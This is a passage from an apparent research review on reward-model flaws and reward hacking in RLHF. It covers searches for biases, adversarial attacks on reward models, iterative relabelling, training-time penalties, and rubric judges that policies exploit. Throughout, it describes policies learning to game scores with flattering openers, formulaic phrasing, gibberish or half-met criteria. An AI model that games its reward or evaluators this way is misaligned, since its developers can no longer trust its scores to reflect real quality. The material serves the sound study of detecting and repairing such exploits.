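The screening and testing take about 9,800 pairs in total. Screening reduces the number of pairs needed but can miss a real effect, since a feature with a true win rate of 55% has about a 9% chance of winning no more than half of the 200 screening pairs. Reusing those 200 pairs in the later test would bias the results, because the five features were chosen partly due to chance in those same pairs.

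The developer should also record the average score gap, because a win rate doesn't show how strong a preference is. The published margins of error for triple spaces imply that the gap had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points across pairs. With that much variation, about 180 pairs are enough to detect an average gap of 0.5 points. In the earlier example, a bonus of that size raised the share of responses with "Great question" from 1% to 60%.

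### When a rewrite changes two things

All of these designs assume that the two versions of a response differ in only one feature. In one example from He and colleagues, the rewrite was supposed to add a question about which type of wave the user meant, but it also removed an irrelevant question about water on the moon. The score rose by 2.5 points, and part of that increase could have come from the removal.

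Several published examples from the Skywork search have a similar problem. The original response to a conspiracy theory was sometimes just "I can't help with that", and the rewrite added a sentence about seeing a mental health professional. The reward model might have favoured any extra sentence after such a curt refusal. A developer could check by scoring the original response with a neutral sentence of the same length added.

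The choice of rewriter also affects which features the search selects. The search used only GPT-5 mini until the validation stage, so it tended to select features that worked with that model's rewrites. For example, using long bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos raised the score by 6.4 points with GPT-5 mini's rewrites, but only by 0.3 and 1.0 with the other two rewriters, and this candidate failed the final test. Using several rewriters revealed the problem, but Bharadwaj and colleagues used only GPT-4o, so their experiment had no such check.

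Language models can grade the rewrites. Wang and colleagues found that at least 95% of each rewriter's output scored 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the intended feature. But the grader, GPT-5 mini, was also one of the rewriters, so it may miss side effects that it introduces itself.

### When the judge has the same bias

A search that relies on a judge can't find a bias that the judge shares. If both the reward model and the judge favour flattery, J(A) is above 0.5, so the search treats flattery as a legitimate preference and drops it from the candidate biases. This is a realistic concern, since the judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the flattering version far more often than people did. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases and found that even strong ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several.

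The image audit has a similar problem because its race and gender classifier was built on CLIP, which was also one of the reward models under test. The researchers based the classifier's categories on photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender, but CLIP's errors could still affect the labels.

A judge can also reject something that people would want. Claude usually chose the version without the suggestion to seek support if a conspiracy theory is causing distress, but some people might welcome that suggestion. Human comparisons on a few hundred pairs per surviving feature would help settle such cases and would cost far less than using people throughout the search.

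### What a search can't put into words

Wang and colleagues tested what their search would miss by planting known preferences in a reward model, such as a bonus for opening with "Sure" or "Certainly". The language model that proposed features could often identify the planted feature even when random noise was much larger than the bonus. It did best when some of the sampled answers had the feature and others did not. If no sampled answer has the feature, the scores contain no evidence of it, and the search can find it only through a lucky chain of variations like the one that began with a typo.

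The search also discouraged features that would require major changes to a response, such as a weak argument or a bad overall plan, because those are hard to isolate in a rewrite. Other faults may have no short description, such as a particular mixture of tone, length and vocabulary. Optimising against the score can produce such faults without anyone having to name them first, but someone still has to recognise them in the output. The image audit measured race, gender and sexual content, so it would not have detected a drift toward, say, younger faces.

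Exhaustive token search needs no hypothesis, but it is practical only for single-token answers. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 16 billion possible two-token answers.

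## Repairing a reward model, and whether repair is enough

Developers can sometimes correct a blind spot without new training data, for example by removing a bias direction from the reward model's activations. More often, they add preference pairs that the reward model is likely to get wrong and retrain it. Repairs of this second kind differ mainly in where the pairs come from.

### Pairs that differ in one quality

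Bharadwaj and colleagues had to know which features were causing problems before they could write corrective pairs. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start instead from the qualities a good answer should have. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to identify what matters for a given question, such as accuracy or relevance, and then to rewrite existing answers so that they are better or worse in one of those respects. Pairing an accurate answer with a copy that contains a factual error, for example, teaches the reward model to penalise the error.

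Other pairs teach the reward model what to ignore. Suppose two answers to a question about tax are attached to a question about growing tomatoes. Neither answer is any use, so Crome labels the pair a tie, even if one answer is longer and better formatted. For a tie with a score gap of d, the loss is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

The loss on a pair of tied answers is lowest, at 0.69, when their scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when the scores are two points apart. Training on ties doesn't require a list of shortcuts such as length or formatting, because the tied answers vary in the same ways real answers do.

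Crome raised the accuracy of a Bradley-Terry reward model built on Gemma-2-9B from 79.1% to 85.5% on the original RewardBench. Most of the gain came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.1%. Srivastava and colleagues also had Crome and the ordinary reward model each pick the best of 32 responses. GPT-4 judged Crome's pick better in 45% of comparisons and worse in 22%, and the rest were ties.

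The researchers also trained a version of Crome that compares two responses directly, and tested it on the small rewrites in reWordBench. It did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of rewrite, but its accuracy was about a fifth lower than on the unaltered pairs. They did not train a policy with Crome, so the experiments don't show how well it works when a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes.

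### Training against an attacker

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to do that searching. Their attacker learns by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. As long as the target's score is above the average for the starting model's responses, the attacker's reward is

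target's score − λ × second model's score,

where λ is between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, a response that gets 1.5 from the target and −1 from the second model earns 11.5. A response that gets 1.5 from both earns −13.5, so the attacker gains nothing by writing well.

The attacker found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. A Skywork model with 27 billion parameters gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. One of Nvidia's models rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and another rewarded answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attacker's response was worse in 79% to 100% of the pairs they checked, depending on the reward model.

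Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs of responses to its training data. In each pair, the rejected response was a successful attack, and the preferred response was an ordinary one that the reward model scored above average. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked that one. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary one.

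In a test that used a larger reward model as the standard of quality, the repair raised the policy's best score only slightly and mainly delayed the decline. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would hardly have noticed the repair. The procedure took about three times as much compute as ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the resulting policy worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to one another.

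Like disagreement within an ensemble, the attack can't reveal a flaw that both reward models share. Its failure after two rounds therefore shows only that the reward model resists this attacker, and a different search might still succeed.

### Labelling what the policy writes now

Policy training turns up responses that the reward model overrates, so developers can also improve coverage by labelling the policy's latest output. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers.

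In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts and the larger model labelled the answers. The researchers then trained a new reward model, followed by a new policy. The gap between the reward model's scores and the larger model's narrowed from round to round. The improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping the labels from every round and restarting each policy from the original fine-tuned model. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. A developer who repairs the reward model halfway through a run may therefore have to discard the policy as well. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million, so larger models may behave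 differently.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. With a 9-billion-parameter policy, fewer than 20,000 labels gave the same win rate as 200,000 labels on the starting model's responses. Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

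Both experiments used a reward model to simulate the labellers and then to judge the policy. They therefore leave out the systematic errors that human labellers make, which collecting new labels would not remove.

### Writing penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues corrected the reward model's scores while the policy trained, without changing the reward model itself. They tested their method, Dynalize, on short stories and on replies by an AI counsellor. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgements. They measured counselling quality separately with MindEval, an outside benchmark in which a language model rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6.

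With the reward model alone, the policy's reward rose throughout training, while its MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 over the last quarter of the run. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The story-writing run described earlier declined in the same way, until almost every story contained "galactic". The habits also appeared in the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In the story-writing run, the share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum used as the source of the prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

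Dynalize looks for such habits as they develop:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses to 16 prompts. It sees their scores and which ones scored above the average for their prompt.
2. It describes a fault that the high-scoring responses share, such as asking several questions at once. The fault must appear in responses to at least two prompts, and a second check rejects it if an existing penalty already covers it.
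3. A smaller language model checks every new response against the current list of penalties. Each one that applies takes 0.5 points off the score.
4. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses trigger it.

Suppose each penalty subtracts 0.5 from a reply's score. A reply that scores 1.4 but triggers three penalties gets a reward of −0.1, and a reply that scores 0.8 and triggers one gets 0.3, so training now favours the second. The reward model's scores still determine the ranking of replies that trigger the same number of penalties.

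The penalties for counselling covered long restatements of what the patient had just said, menus of options and unrequested lectures on psychology. Those for stories covered faults such as villains who give up their beliefs after one short speech. The table gives the benchmark results, where "late average" means the average over the last quarter of training.

| | Counselling, best | Counselling, late average | Stories, best | Stories, late average |
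|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Even without Dynalize, a developer could avoid much of the decline by keeping the best checkpoint. Dynalize's gains over that checkpoint are smaller than the late averages suggest, at 0.23 points for counselling and 3.2 for stories, but they show that the penalties did more than stop the policy from getting worse.

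In counselling, much of the late difference came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural rather than formulaic. The score on this criterion was 3.66 with Dynalize and 2.52 without, while the scores for clinical accuracy were closer, at 3.73 and 3.54. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other judges rated the same counselling sessions and found late differences of 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 from the first judge.

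Dynalize reduces these habits but does not eliminate them. At the end of counselling training, the average reply still had almost two of the faults on the full list, compared with more than four without the penalties. The method also can't penalize a habit until it has spread. "Okay" became more common at the same rate as before until a penalty covered it. If a fault appears in 10% of responses, a sample of 32 has about an 84% chance of including it for at least two prompts. For a fault in 1% of responses, the chance is about 4%, so a rare but dangerous kind of answer could easily be missed.

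### Retraining the reward model on its own failures

The penalties gave Baldo and colleagues a list of what the counselling policy had exploited, along with thousands of examples. They used these to test whether they could simply fix the reward model. They chose responses that triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, then paired each with a penalised response to the same prompt. This added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so.

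The reward model was 78.61% accurate on the test set, compared with 78.48% before retraining. When the researchers trained a new policy with it, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. They searched again and found 15 faults, which they describe as mostly different from the first set. They conclude that a policy is likely to find other ways to exploit a reward model even after developers correct specific biases.

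The two lists overlap more than this conclusion suggests. At least six of the 15 faults on the new list closely match faults on the old one. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both lists under the same name, and both include restating the patient's words before a question, offering a menu of answers and lecturing on the reasons for a technique. Other faults look new, such as ending a conversation with a single word like "Night." The policy seems to have learned some new exploits and kept several that the retraining was supposed to remove.

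The old faults may have survived because of how the researchers chose the pairs. On average, a response in the top quarter outscores about 88% of all responses. The figure for these pairs was probably lower, because responses with penalties tend to score well, but the old reward model probably still ordered many of them correctly. Pairs that a reward model already orders correctly have little influence on its training. In the adversarial pairs of Bukharin and colleagues, by contrast, the reward model had always scored the rejected response higher.

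Choosing preferred responses by the old scores could also preserve biases that nobody had listed. If the old reward model overrated a reassuring tone, many of the preferred responses would have that tone, and the new labels would carry the same bias. A language model, rather than a psychologist, decided which responses contained a fault. The almost unchanged accuracy is weak evidence of whether the repair worked, since an ordinary test set may contain few of the exploited patterns. New pairs of responses that differ only in, say, the number of questions would be a better test.

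The experiment is good evidence that one plausible round of retraining can fail. But it covers only one task and one way of choosing pairs, so it can't show that retraining is futile in general.

### How far repair can go

Those who expect repair to work can point out that a reward model only has to stay accurate until the policy has learned what it can from it, at which point developers can stop training. Bukharin and colleagues at least doubled the useful length of training with about 2,000 well-chosen pairs. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data also delayed the decline. With better starting models, carefully checked labels and several rounds of attacks, the remaining errors might be too small or too rare to matter in a run of realistic length.

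The opposing argument is that labels can't determine the score of every possible response, and training pushes a policy toward the responses that score highest, so fixing the largest error still leaves the next largest for the policy to exploit. Baldo and colleagues doubt that any reward model, or combination of them, can remain free of exploits on its own. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise recommends updating the scorer along with the policy. It adds that these updates still need human preference data, because scores that a model generates for itself are too easy to exploit.

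A calculation shows how both sides could be right. Suppose three kinds of bad response each make up 0.1% of the starting model's output, and the reward model overrates them by 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 points. The developer trains a policy to the optimum with β = 0.1, then repairs one flaw at a time and trains a new policy after each repair. The table gives each kind's share of each policy's output.

| Flaws repaired | First flaw (1.2) | Second flaw (1.0) | Third flaw (0.8) | All other responses |
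|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 12% | 2% | 0.5% |
| First | under 0.1% | 85% | 11% | 4% |
| First and second | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 75% | 25% |
| All three | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

Each of the first two repairs completely removes the flaw it targets, but most of the new policy's responses are still bad. A developer who stopped after one round would conclude that repair can't work. The third repair solves the problem, but only because this reward model had exactly three flaws and none of the repairs created another.

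The disagreement is therefore largely about how many serious flaws a real reward model has, and whether repairs remove them faster than they introduce new ones. One round of retraining can't answer that. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, which is more informative, and found smaller errors each time but never none. So far, repairs have allowed longer training, but none of these experiments produced a fixed reward model that a policy could optimise indefinitely.

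### Rubrics can be exploited too

The problem can remain when a rubric replaces the reward model. People can read the rubric's criteria, but a language model still has to judge whether a response meets them, and the list may leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both weaknesses on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

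They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they had three leading language models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge on medical questions, all three rejected 39% of these judgments early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

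Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. The most common was to accept half of a two-part requirement. For example, a criterion might ask for a drug's dose and its main side effect, and the judge would give full credit for the dose alone.

A stronger judge did not fix gaps in the rubric. After training with that judge, the three checking models picked the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but picked the original model's on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

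Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. It is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong. The researchers did not train with rebalanced rubrics to test this explanation, and they relied on other language models to judge quality.

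A policy can learn to exploit a judge's hidden preferences even when the rubric is sound. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bonus of 0.5 to a rubric judge's score when a response contained a feature such as self-praise, a blessing or certain words. A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478.

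The policy learned to exploit a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, for example, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and their use rose sharply at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers and didn't rise sharply until step 478. Because the researchers planted these biases, the experiment shows how a policy finds a bias but not how often real judges have one. It suggests that a short trial run could miss a bias that dominates a longer run.

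Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make a rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of its criteria for each prompt at each training step. All responses to a prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores were still comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one vague criterion, such as "well organised", is then rewarded only some of the time.

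Yang and colleagues used a weaker judge for training and a stronger one to check the results. For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak when every criterion counted, and 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. Late in training, the average score was 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without it. Other gains were smaller, and in one of the 12 comparisons there was none. They ran each condition only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

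Random dropping works less well when several criteria in a rubric overlap. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group raises that chance to 50%, and it improved results in both subjects and at every model size.

Dropout leaves the faulty criteria in the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs them before training, and presents this as an addition to methods that act during training. Such repairs are more direct than retraining a reward model, because a developer who sees a policy exploiting a vague criterion can rewrite that criterion. It is unclear whether rubrics also withstand more optimisation than preference reward models, because the three experiments on rubric exploitation did not train a comparable policy with a preference reward model.
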